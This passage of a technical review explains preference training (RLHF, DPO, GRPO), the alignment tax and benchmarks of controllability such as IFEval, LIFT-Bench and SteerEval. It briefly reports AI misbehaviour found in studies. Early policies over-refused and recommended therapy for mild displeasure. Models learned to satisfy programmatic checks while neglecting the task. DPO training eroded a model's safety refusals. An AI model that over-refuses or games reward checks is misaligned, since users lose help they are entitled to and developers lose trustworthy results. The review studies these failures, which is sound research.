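The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted. A reward model trained only on one kind did much worse at predicting the other than random guessing, which would be right half the time. For example, if someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives a detailed plan a high score, while the harmlessness labels favour a refusal.

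Training on both kinds of label largely solved this problem for large reward models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from reasonable ones, and therefore better at applying the right standard to each.

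The policies were harder to balance. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly worried that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

Bai and colleagues traced the fault to how they had collected the labels. A policy can score very well on harmful requests just by saying that it can't answer, which is much easier to learn than giving good advice. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, as a hostage negotiator would. The data contained few such replies beyond the first exchange, because red-teamers always continued from the worse reply. The policy could therefore learn from the labels what to avoid, but not what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look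 like.

As a partial fix, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advised others to have labellers choose the better reply during red-teaming too, but labellers in an early trial sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and also choose the least harmful one. The final models trained on both goals were still very helpful and much harder to provoke than those trained on helpfulness alone.

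Honesty received less attention. The researchers told labellers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and labellers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. In one test, which used a question about American presidential elections, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent explanation with several errors to a better reply that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. A person had written both replies, so they may have differed from the text the reward model had learned to judge.

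### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. A high tax would give developers a reason to keep using models without this training. OpenAI's added term was meant to reduce it. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, first without worked examples in the prompt, then with them. Higher is better, and scores on different tests are not comparable.

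| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

The extra term recovered most of the losses when the prompt contained examples, but very little of the loss on DROP without examples. Reinforcement learning may not have caused that loss, since a model trained only to imitate labellers' demonstrations showed a similar drop, scoring 15.8 on the same test.

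A stronger KL penalty could not replace the extra term. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2 on the smallest model, a hundred times its usual value, the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 remained and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve abilities that those prompts never require. The extra term uses a much wider range of text, but the researchers acknowledged that it can also preserve undesirable behavior learned from that text.

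Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much lower alignment tax in 2022 without mixing in any of the original training text. Their small models got worse on standard tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. The choice of tests can't fully explain the difference from OpenAI's results, because both groups used HellaSwag, where OpenAI's largest model scored worse after ordinary PPO. The training also differed in several ways, such as Anthropic's models not being trained to imitate labellers' demonstrations, and nobody tested which difference mattered.

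The same training improved the largest Anthropic model's performance on programming problems, even though the preference data contained hardly any code. Giving the model a suitable prompt, without any preference training, worked slightly better.

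## Can a model learn preferences without a reward model?

RLHF with PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts the reward. PPO compares this prediction with the actual reward. The policy must also generate new answers one token at a time throughout training, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as slow.

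PPO is also easy to run badly. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with small batches cut this to 18.0%, while PPO with larger batches and two other adjustments raised it to 44.4%.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO in 2023 to avoid most of this work. It needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on stored preference labels much as a base model trains on text.

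### Replacing the reward with the policy

The derivation starts from the formula for the best possible policy, π*, under a KL penalty of strength β. Solved for the reward, it reads:

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y given x) / ρ(y given x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is impractical to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, both rewards contain β ln Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it:

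r(x, w) − r(x, l) = β ln( π*(w given x) / ρ(w given x) ) − β ln( π*(l given x) / ρ(l given x) )

In the earlier example, where the rewards were 2 and 0 and β was 1, the happy continuation rose from 10% to 45% and the neutral one fell from 90% to 55%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.51 and −0.49. Each equals the reward minus ln Z, which is 0.49 here, so they differ by 2, the same as the rewards.

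The final step replaces π* with π, the policy in training, and fits it to the labels in the way that RLHF fits a reward model:

loss = −average of ln σ( β ln( π(w given x) / ρ(w given x) ) − β ln( π(l given x) / ρ(l given x) ) )

In this loss, β times an answer's log-ratio replaces the reward model's score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They prove that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function can be written in this form after adding a suitable constant for each prompt. These constants change neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

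### What one update does

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −1. The policy makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The logistic function turns this into a predicted preference of about 57%, and the loss, which is the negative natural log of that probability, is about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the margin is 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is about 0.69.

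The gradient for one pair shows which way the update pushes the policy:

gradient of loss = −β × σ( implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w ) × ( gradient of ln π(w given x) − gradient of ln π(l given x) )

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The middle factor is the probability that the policy currently assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.43 in the example and would be 0.57 if the two log-ratios were swapped. Pairs that the policy gets wrong therefore influence training more than pairs it gets right.

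With β at 0.1, this factor shrinks slowly. Predicting the labeller's choice with 95% probability requires a margin of 2.94, or a gap of about 29 between the log-ratios. At β = 0.5, a gap of about 6 is enough. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, as in RLHF.

The middle factor is also the only part of the gradient that contains the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues tested a simpler method without this factor, called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote "when" dozens of times in a row.

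### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews. They used the same size of GPT-2 as Ziegler and colleagues, and the model had to continue a review positively from its first two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier served as the known reward and supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so the test used no human judges. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and made six pairs from each set.

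They then trained policies in 22 runs with different settings and plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. The two methods share an objective, so the difference in reward reflects how close each came to the optimum. The PPO policies of 2019 had also fallen short of the optimum.

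The second test used Reddit posts and the human preference labels from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. The models had 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was the judge. It rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. PPO's results also fell sharply when the sampling temperature rose, while DPO's were steadier. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

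People also compared some of DPO's Reddit summaries directly with PPO's, and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's only 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, but 54% of the time when also asked to consider concision. The researchers used the second wording for their main results because it matched people's choices better. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with one another (67% against 65%), but a lead of a few points means little with this kind of judge, because a change in the question's wording can reverse it.

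The third test, on single replies in conversation, used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the only judge. DPO improved on the replies that labellers had chosen in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which needs far more computation. The researchers found no setting at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base model, so they used the 128-reply method as a rough substitute for PPO. The test is therefore stronger evidence that DPO works on dialogue than that it matches RLHF.

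GPT-4 could also prefer a reply that contained a factual error. One user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The dataset's reply was a question about what the main points should be. DPO's reply falsely described African Americans as "then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States", and GPT-4 chose it for being more detailed.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

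The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. A real network can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method does better when this assumption fails, given unlimited labels and perfect training.

| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network cannot |
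|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Both reach the optimum | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

A reward model much smaller than the policy, such as InstructGPT's, may be unable to represent the true reward, and DPO would then have the advantage. RLHF can have the advantage when a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, because the reward model then has a simpler function to learn than the policy does.

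Limited data can also favour RLHF. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which the reward depends on only a few of many features. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, DPO's error shrinks no faster than in proportion to 10,000 divided by the number of labels. With a reward model designed to look for a few important features, the 10,000 can fall to about 92, ignoring constants. The case is deliberately simple, so these numbers don't predict how many labels a language model needs.

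*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy worse even when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. In the paper's example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each the same probability. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore always lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward.

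Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ. With β at 2, θ settles near 0.5, and the three probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.88, although no label was misleading. In RLHF, a reward model with a separate score for each answer would also learn from the few comparisons involving the second answer, and training the policy on those scores would then lower θ.

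The example shows that DPO's result can depend on which pairs the researchers happened to compare. It doesn't show how often DPO fails in practice, and no language model is as restricted as the policy in the example. Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to the loss so that the policy's limits distort the implicit reward less. In their tests on language models, the method matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO.

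### Answers missing from the labels

DPO trains only on the two answers in each label, so its loss doesn't directly control the probability of anything else the policy might write. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and one label, ranking the first above the second. The reference model gives those two answers 50% each and the third 0%. DPO's loss is minimized whenever the second answer's probability is zero, even if the first has 10% and the third has 90%. RLHF would keep the third at zero, because the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes.

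The example violates the condition that the reference model gives every answer some probability. But in a small simulation that did not depend on a zero probability, DPO still raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was missing from the labels.

The chosen answer's probability can also fall, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3, and the same loss of 0.55, as +2 and −1 did in the worked example. But the chosen answer is then 37% as probable as it was under the reference model, and the probability lost by both answers has gone to other answers.

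Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this effect even when they trained on one prompt with one-token answers. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether they agreed with a statement. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. "No" had become more likely relative to "Never", as the label required, but the model had moved towards the opposite answer.

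Training can lower the probability of the preferred answer because the model uses the same parameters for both answers. "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. The parts their representations share largely cancel in the update, and the remaining difference can raise the probability of an unrelated or opposite token. The fall can also be harmless. When researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place.

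With longer answers, the effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful replies. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term that rewards imitating the chosen answers. Collecting labels on pairs that differ clearly may therefore matter more for DPO than for RLHF, because in RLHF the policy would write some of the harmful replies during training and the reward model could give them low scores.

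### Comparisons with well-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues repeated the dialogue comparison with 7-billion-parameter models in 2024 and tuned PPO more carefully. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. This reverses the order found for summaries in 2023, which suggests that DPO's early lead was partly due to poorly tuned PPO.

The difference was much larger on a set of safety labels, where the starting model had learned from quite different text. Evaluation models rated 99.5% of PPO's replies as safe, compared with 55.4% of DPO's. DPO reached 71.8% after the researchers trained the starting model to imitate safe answers from the same dataset. They then had the policy write new answers, used a reward model to label them and ran DPO again. After four rounds, 99.9% of its replies were rated safe, although they remained much less helpful than PPO's.

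Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on correct and incorrect programs from a dataset of hard programming problems. The model then solved 0% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% before preference training and 22.4% with PPO. Many of its programs were meaningless fragments.

Ivison and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by training 13-billion-parameter models with PPO and DPO on the same labels. They used five datasets and 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. PPO scored higher with every dataset, but only by 0.7 points out of 100 on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, while DPO was ahead by 2.5 on truthfulness.

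The choice of labels mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score of models trained with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The researchers tried both DPO and PPO on five datasets, and DPO with the best dataset beat PPO with any of the other four. A group with limited computing power would probably gain more by spending extra money on labels than by switching to PPO.

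### Training on fresh answers

Much of DPO's disadvantage seems to come from training on answers written by an earlier model rather than from its loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they refreshed the copy of the policy that wrote the answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers. In the online version, the latest policy wrote new ones for every training update. In the intermediate versions, they refreshed the copy every few updates.

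They also tested GRPO, which doesn't use PPO's value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely.

All the methods started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows how often two OpenAI models, used as judges, preferred each version's answers to a standard set of reference answers, after correcting for length.

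| Training on users' requests | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| DPO, copy refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% |

The results in mathematics were similar. Offline DPO raised accuracy on one set of problems from 47.4% to 53.7%, while GRPO and every version of DPO with fresher answers scored between 57% and 59%. Refreshing the copy that generates the answers only every 100 updates was enough, which makes training more efficient because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

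These gains required a reward model again, at least for users' requests. People couldn't label new answers at that speed, so a reward model scored them, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The stronger versions of DPO therefore avoid PPO and its value model, but give up the simplicity of learning directly from stored human labels. The win rates also came from model judges, so it's unclear whether people would see such a large difference.

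### Preference training beside other rewards

According to Lanchantin and colleagues, developers in 2025 used reward models based on human preferences for open-ended requests, and automatic checks for mathematics, code and other tasks whose answers a program can verify. GRPO had become widely used after its success in training models that reason at length before answering. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several methods that drop the value model to save computing power and memory.

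In the mathematics experiments, a program compared each final answer with the known correct one, treating 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so there was no reward model to exploit. For DPO, the researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They skipped about half of the problems in each batch because the answers were all right or all wrong and couldn't be paired. This kind of check wouldn't work for the tenant's letter to her landlord, because there is no correct letter to compare it with.

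A written rubric can cover some of these open-ended cases. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which people wrote the criteria for a harmless answer and a language model applied them to produce the preference labels. The model replaces the human labeller, and the training that follows stays the same.

Judging answers on separate criteria also seems to help. The best dataset in Ivison and colleagues' comparison had no human labels and included separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. DPO trained on the average of these scores did slightly better than DPO trained on a single overall score for the same answers (61.0 against 60.3).

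Developers can combine automatic checks and preference rewards in one training run. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics problems and users' requests in every batch, using a program to check the mathematics answers and a reward model to score the others. This gave better average results than training on either kind of task alone. It also produced better answers to open-ended requests than training only on the reward model's scores.

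## How is controllability measured?

A test of control has to compare what someone specified with what the model did. Researchers use five main kinds of test, and each misses something a user might notice.

| Kind of test | What varies | What it scores | Usual scorer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | The model | Which of two answers is better | People or a model judge | Whether either answer did what was specified |
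| Attribute score | Strength of training or steering | How much of one quality the text has | A classifier or model judge | Whether the text still does its job |
| Checkable constraints | Constraints in the prompt | Whether the answer obeys each one | A program | Requests that a program can't check |
| Trade-off sweep | Weights on competing goals | The combinations of outcomes reached | A reward model | Whether a setting does what the user expects |
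| Graded requests | Size or precision of the request | How closely the output matches it | A formula or model judge | Qualities that nobody chose to measure |

### Win rates and attribute scores

Win rates are weak evidence of users' control because judges usually pick the better answer overall. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks for a letter of at most 160 characters, and one model writes 400 characters and another 900. A judge may well prefer the shorter letter, which counts as a win although neither model obeyed the limit. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) objects to rankings because they record relative quality and so can't measure how far an answer is from the request. InstructGPT's labellers partly avoided this problem by also recording whether each answer obeyed the prompt's constraints.

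A win rate measures developers' control better if the judges are told which quality the developers were aiming for, as when Ziegler and colleagues asked judges which continuation was happiest.

An attribute score measures the target directly. For example, a classifier might rate how positive texts are as researchers increase the strength of training. But gibberish can also score high, as it did when the 2019 policy was trained without a KL penalty. Researchers therefore plot the attribute score against the KL divergence, as on the reward-KL frontier, or against a fluency rating. The fluency rating is closer to what readers care about, though a fluent text can still ignore the question.

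Measured controllability also depends on how researchers try to control the model. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested activation steering, which changes the numbers (activations) a network computes internally while it writes. They found a direction in the activations that separated angry text from other text, and shifted the activations along it at successive stages of training. ChatGPT then rated how angry the outputs were. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the ratings rose sharply. The model could already write angrily at earlier stages when prompted, so a low score under steering doesn't mean that a user couldn't get an angry letter by asking for one.

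### Constraints that a program can check

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduce IFEval, a benchmark that uses only instructions a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or a requirement to mention a keyword at least three times. They wanted a test that anyone could repeat with the same result, without relying on human judges, who are slow and expensive, or model judges, which may be biased. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types.

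Researchers count successes by instruction or by prompt. If a model meets two of the three constraints in one prompt and the only constraint in another, its instruction-level score is 75%, because it met three of four constraints. Its prompt-level score is 50%, because it met every constraint in only one of the two prompts. Each score also has a strict version and a loose one, which allows some extra formatting, such as an introductory line before the answer. Researchers often average all four scores. On that average, the InternLM2 models scored about 48%, second and third among models of similar size at the time, according to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024).

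IFEval measures something that general tests of quality can miss. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training on a smaller, better-chosen set of examples improved models on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval results.

A model can also do well on familiar constraints without learning to obey constraints in general. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a harder benchmark with 58 types of constraint that models are unlikely to have trained on, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. *Inverse IFEval* tests models on instructions that go against the conventions they learn in training. Most benchmarks of this kind are in English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), but IFEval has a version for French, Japanese and Spanish.

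A program cannot easily verify many of the constraints real users set, as the paper on IFBench acknowledges. It can check whether the tenant's letter mentions Friday, but not whether the letter is firm without being rude. A text can also pass every check and still be useless. This matters more when developers use the same programs as rewards in training, because the model can learn to satisfy the checks and neglect the task.

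Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tried to close this gap by checking content as well as form. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model writes a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline and attach constraints to particular sections. In one task, a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must describe the first official tournament, be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check the constraints they can, and a language model judges the rest.

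The table gives average scores out of 1 for some of the 17 models tested. In tasks without an outline, every constraint applies to the whole document.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
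| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The best models nearly always met constraints on a section but did much worse when constraints applied to the whole document, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. Oddly, GPT-5 nano, a small model, did as well as GPT-5.5 on the whole-document tasks. Larger models may follow such constraints poorly, but the judge may also misgrade long texts.

Adding constraints elsewhere in a document also lowered scores. Goldstein and colleagues kept the constraints on one section fixed and added more to the other sections in steps. At each step, the score on the section with fixed constraints fell by about 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

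The researchers also compared two sets of training tasks. Training on a set that rewards only constraints a program can check barely improved scores on LIFT-Bench, and models often neglected the document to satisfy the constraints. The researchers' own set, which gives most of the reward for content, was much harder to exploit in this way. Training on the first set also lowered scores on AdvancedIF, a separate benchmark with criteria written by experts, while training on their own set did not.

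### Sweeps over trade-offs

Some goals conflict, so a developer or user may want to choose the balance between them. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, used DPO to learn two separate changes to a model with 1 billion parameters, one from labels on helpfulness and the other from labels on verbosity. Two weights set how much of each change to apply:

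new parameters = original parameters + λ₁ × helpfulness change + λ₂ × verbosity change

In a sweep, researchers try many pairs of weights and plot the helpfulness and verbosity of the answers for each. The best settings form a frontier, where improving one quality means giving up some of the other. If one setting scores 7 for helpfulness with answers of 100 words and another scores 6 with answers of 120 words, someone who wants short, helpful answers has no reason to use the second.

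Erdogan's method learns each change using a linear approximation of the model. It gave more helpful answers than ordinary DPO at similar lengths across almost the whole frontier. At verbosity weights well above 1, ordinary DPO sometimes lost much of its helpfulness, while Erdogan's method changed more smoothly.

The evidence is limited because no person read the answers. A reward model scored answers to 100 prompts, but it was trained on much the same labels as the policies, so it may share their errors. A second test checked whether the model gave the preferred answer in each stored pair a higher probability than the other answer, which doesn't require the model to generate any text.

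A control can be hard to use even when its frontier is good. If moving a weight from 0.4 to 0.5 does nothing but moving it to 0.6 halves the length of every answer, the frontier can look excellent while a user struggles to get a medium-length reply.

### Asking for a certain amount of change

Chang and colleagues tested whether models make the change a user asks for, in the right amount, and leave everything else alone. They placed each text on four scales from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each scale uses a formula, such as a word count. A request then becomes a movement from the source text to a target, and three numbers describe how the output differs from that target:

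steering error = distance from the output to the target

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from the source to the target

orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction / distance from the source to the output

Suppose the tenant's draft scores 0.2 for formality and 0.3 for length. She asks for a more formal letter, by which she means a formality of 0.6 at the same length. The model returns a letter that scores 0.5 for formality and 0.7 for length. Formality is 0.1 too low and length is 0.4 too high, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the model fell a quarter short of the requested change in formality. The letter moved 0.3 in formality and 0.4 in length, a total distance of 0.5. Orthogonality is the unrequested change in length divided by that distance, 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

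| What the model returns | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality 0.5, length 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Formality 0.5, length 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The original draft, unchanged | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

On steering error alone, returning the draft unchanged beats the long formal letter. The other two numbers show that the copy ignored the request, while the long letter mostly met it but also changed something the tenant hadn't mentioned. (For the copy, the orthogonality formula divides zero by zero, which the table counts as zero.)

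In the main test, each request changed three of the four qualities. The prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much". The researchers grouped changes into the same broad sizes before scoring them, so that a model didn't lose marks for failing to guess an exact number. Among the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at making the right amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. But larger models still made many changes nobody had asked for. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality, the measure of these unrequested changes, at 0.718.

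When a prompt asked for harder text without mentioning formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request called for changing difficulty and formality in the same direction, but 0.535 when it called for opposite directions. Collections of real chats contain few requests for unusual combinations, such as text that is more formal but shorter, so a benchmark built from them could miss this weakness. Chang and colleagues instead gave every combination equal weight.

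Telling a model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning with steering error as the penalty worked better. In a simpler test with two scales, it cut an 8-billion-parameter model's average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119. Average orthogonality hardly changed, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the original figure was misleadingly low because the model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged. When the researchers penalised only orthogonality, it fell to 0.025, but the model became less responsive to requests, with miscalibration rising from 0.986 to 1.463.

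### Asking for something more specific

Requests can also vary in how precisely they specify what to do. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes a benchmark with four levels of difficulty and 1,200 prompts, for which programs can check the responses. The FollowBench benchmark gradually adds constraints on content, situation, style, format and examples. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), FollowBench uses a model as a judge because programs can't check many of these constraints.

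In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test one request at a time, at increasing levels of detail. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features, with three levels in each domain and eight concepts at each level. Level 1 specifies what to express, such as high enthusiasm. Level 2 specifies how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis. Level 3 specifies a detail that anyone can find in the text, such as the word "hooray".

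The researchers tested three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, controlling them either by adding an instruction to the prompt or by activation steering. The simplest successful steering method, DiffMean, takes the model's average activations on texts that express a concept, subtracts its average activations on texts that don't, and adds the difference to its activations as it writes. A stronger method, RePS, trains the steering direction on pairs of answers, one that matches the concept and one that doesn't.

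GPT-4.1-mini gave each reply three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a low score reduces more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. The table shows the harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

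| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering was about as good as prompting at level 1, but at level 3 steering with DiffMean was hardly better than no intervention. Prompting didn't get worse as requests became more specific. So the paper's conclusion that control often weakens at finer levels applies mainly to activation steering. This makes sense because a prompt can name the exact word to use, while an average of activations probably captures a general tone more easily than a specific word.

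Prompting had occasional trouble too. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's score for language features fell from 3.14 at level 2 to 2.10 at level 3. Adding three examples raised the level 3 score to 3.15. SteerEval also covers only one concept and one exchange at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model would still be enthusiastic ten messages later.

### When one score hides a failure

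Stronger steering can raise the concept score while badly damaging other qualities of the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Steerable by Design*. They trained a model, Mancelle-3B, from the start to take instructions about the coming text through a separate channel. For comparison, they tried to control Pythia-2.8B, an older base model that they had fine-tuned on conversations.

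The test paired each of 100 concepts with the same ten unrelated instructions, so a good reply had to include the concept and still follow the instruction. A model judge scored the replies from 0 to 2. For methods with adjustable strength, the table uses the strength that produced the highest concept score.

| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, DiffMean | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
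| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, further trained to follow such prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

DiffMean's replies were almost never coherent and rarely addressed the instruction, yet its concept score was more than twice that of prompting because the judge gave credit for words related to the concept. The concept score alone therefore overstates how much control DiffMean gives.

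Choosing the steering strength by concept score alone shows DiffMean at its worst, so results at other strengths also matter. With no steering, the concept score was 0.28 and the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores was 1.44. At a strength of 0.2, the concept score rose to 0.50 and the harmonic mean fell to 1.01. At 0.4, the concept score was 0.82 and the harmonic mean was 0.25. DiffMean therefore had some effect without destroying the text, but only in a narrow range of strengths. It did less damage to Qwen2.5-3B, a better-trained model, where it reached a concept score of 0.97 with 1.13 for instructions and 0.40 for fluency.

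### How far to trust model judges

Castillo and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, against three people who rated 150 replies without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often two ratings of the same reply matched exactly. The rate of agreement between people is less certain because it is based on only 68 pairs of ratings.

| Score | Judge and person | Two people |
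|---|---|---|
| Concept | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Instruction | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| Fluency | 42.0% | 58.8% |

The judge agreed with people about the concept at least as often as people agreed with one another. It agreed with them less on fluency because it gave lower scores. Of the 88 replies that people gave the top score for fluency, the judge gave 73 a 1. It scored replies too high on following instructions. Of the 22 replies that people thought failed to address the instruction, the judge gave only one a zero and gave ten the top score.

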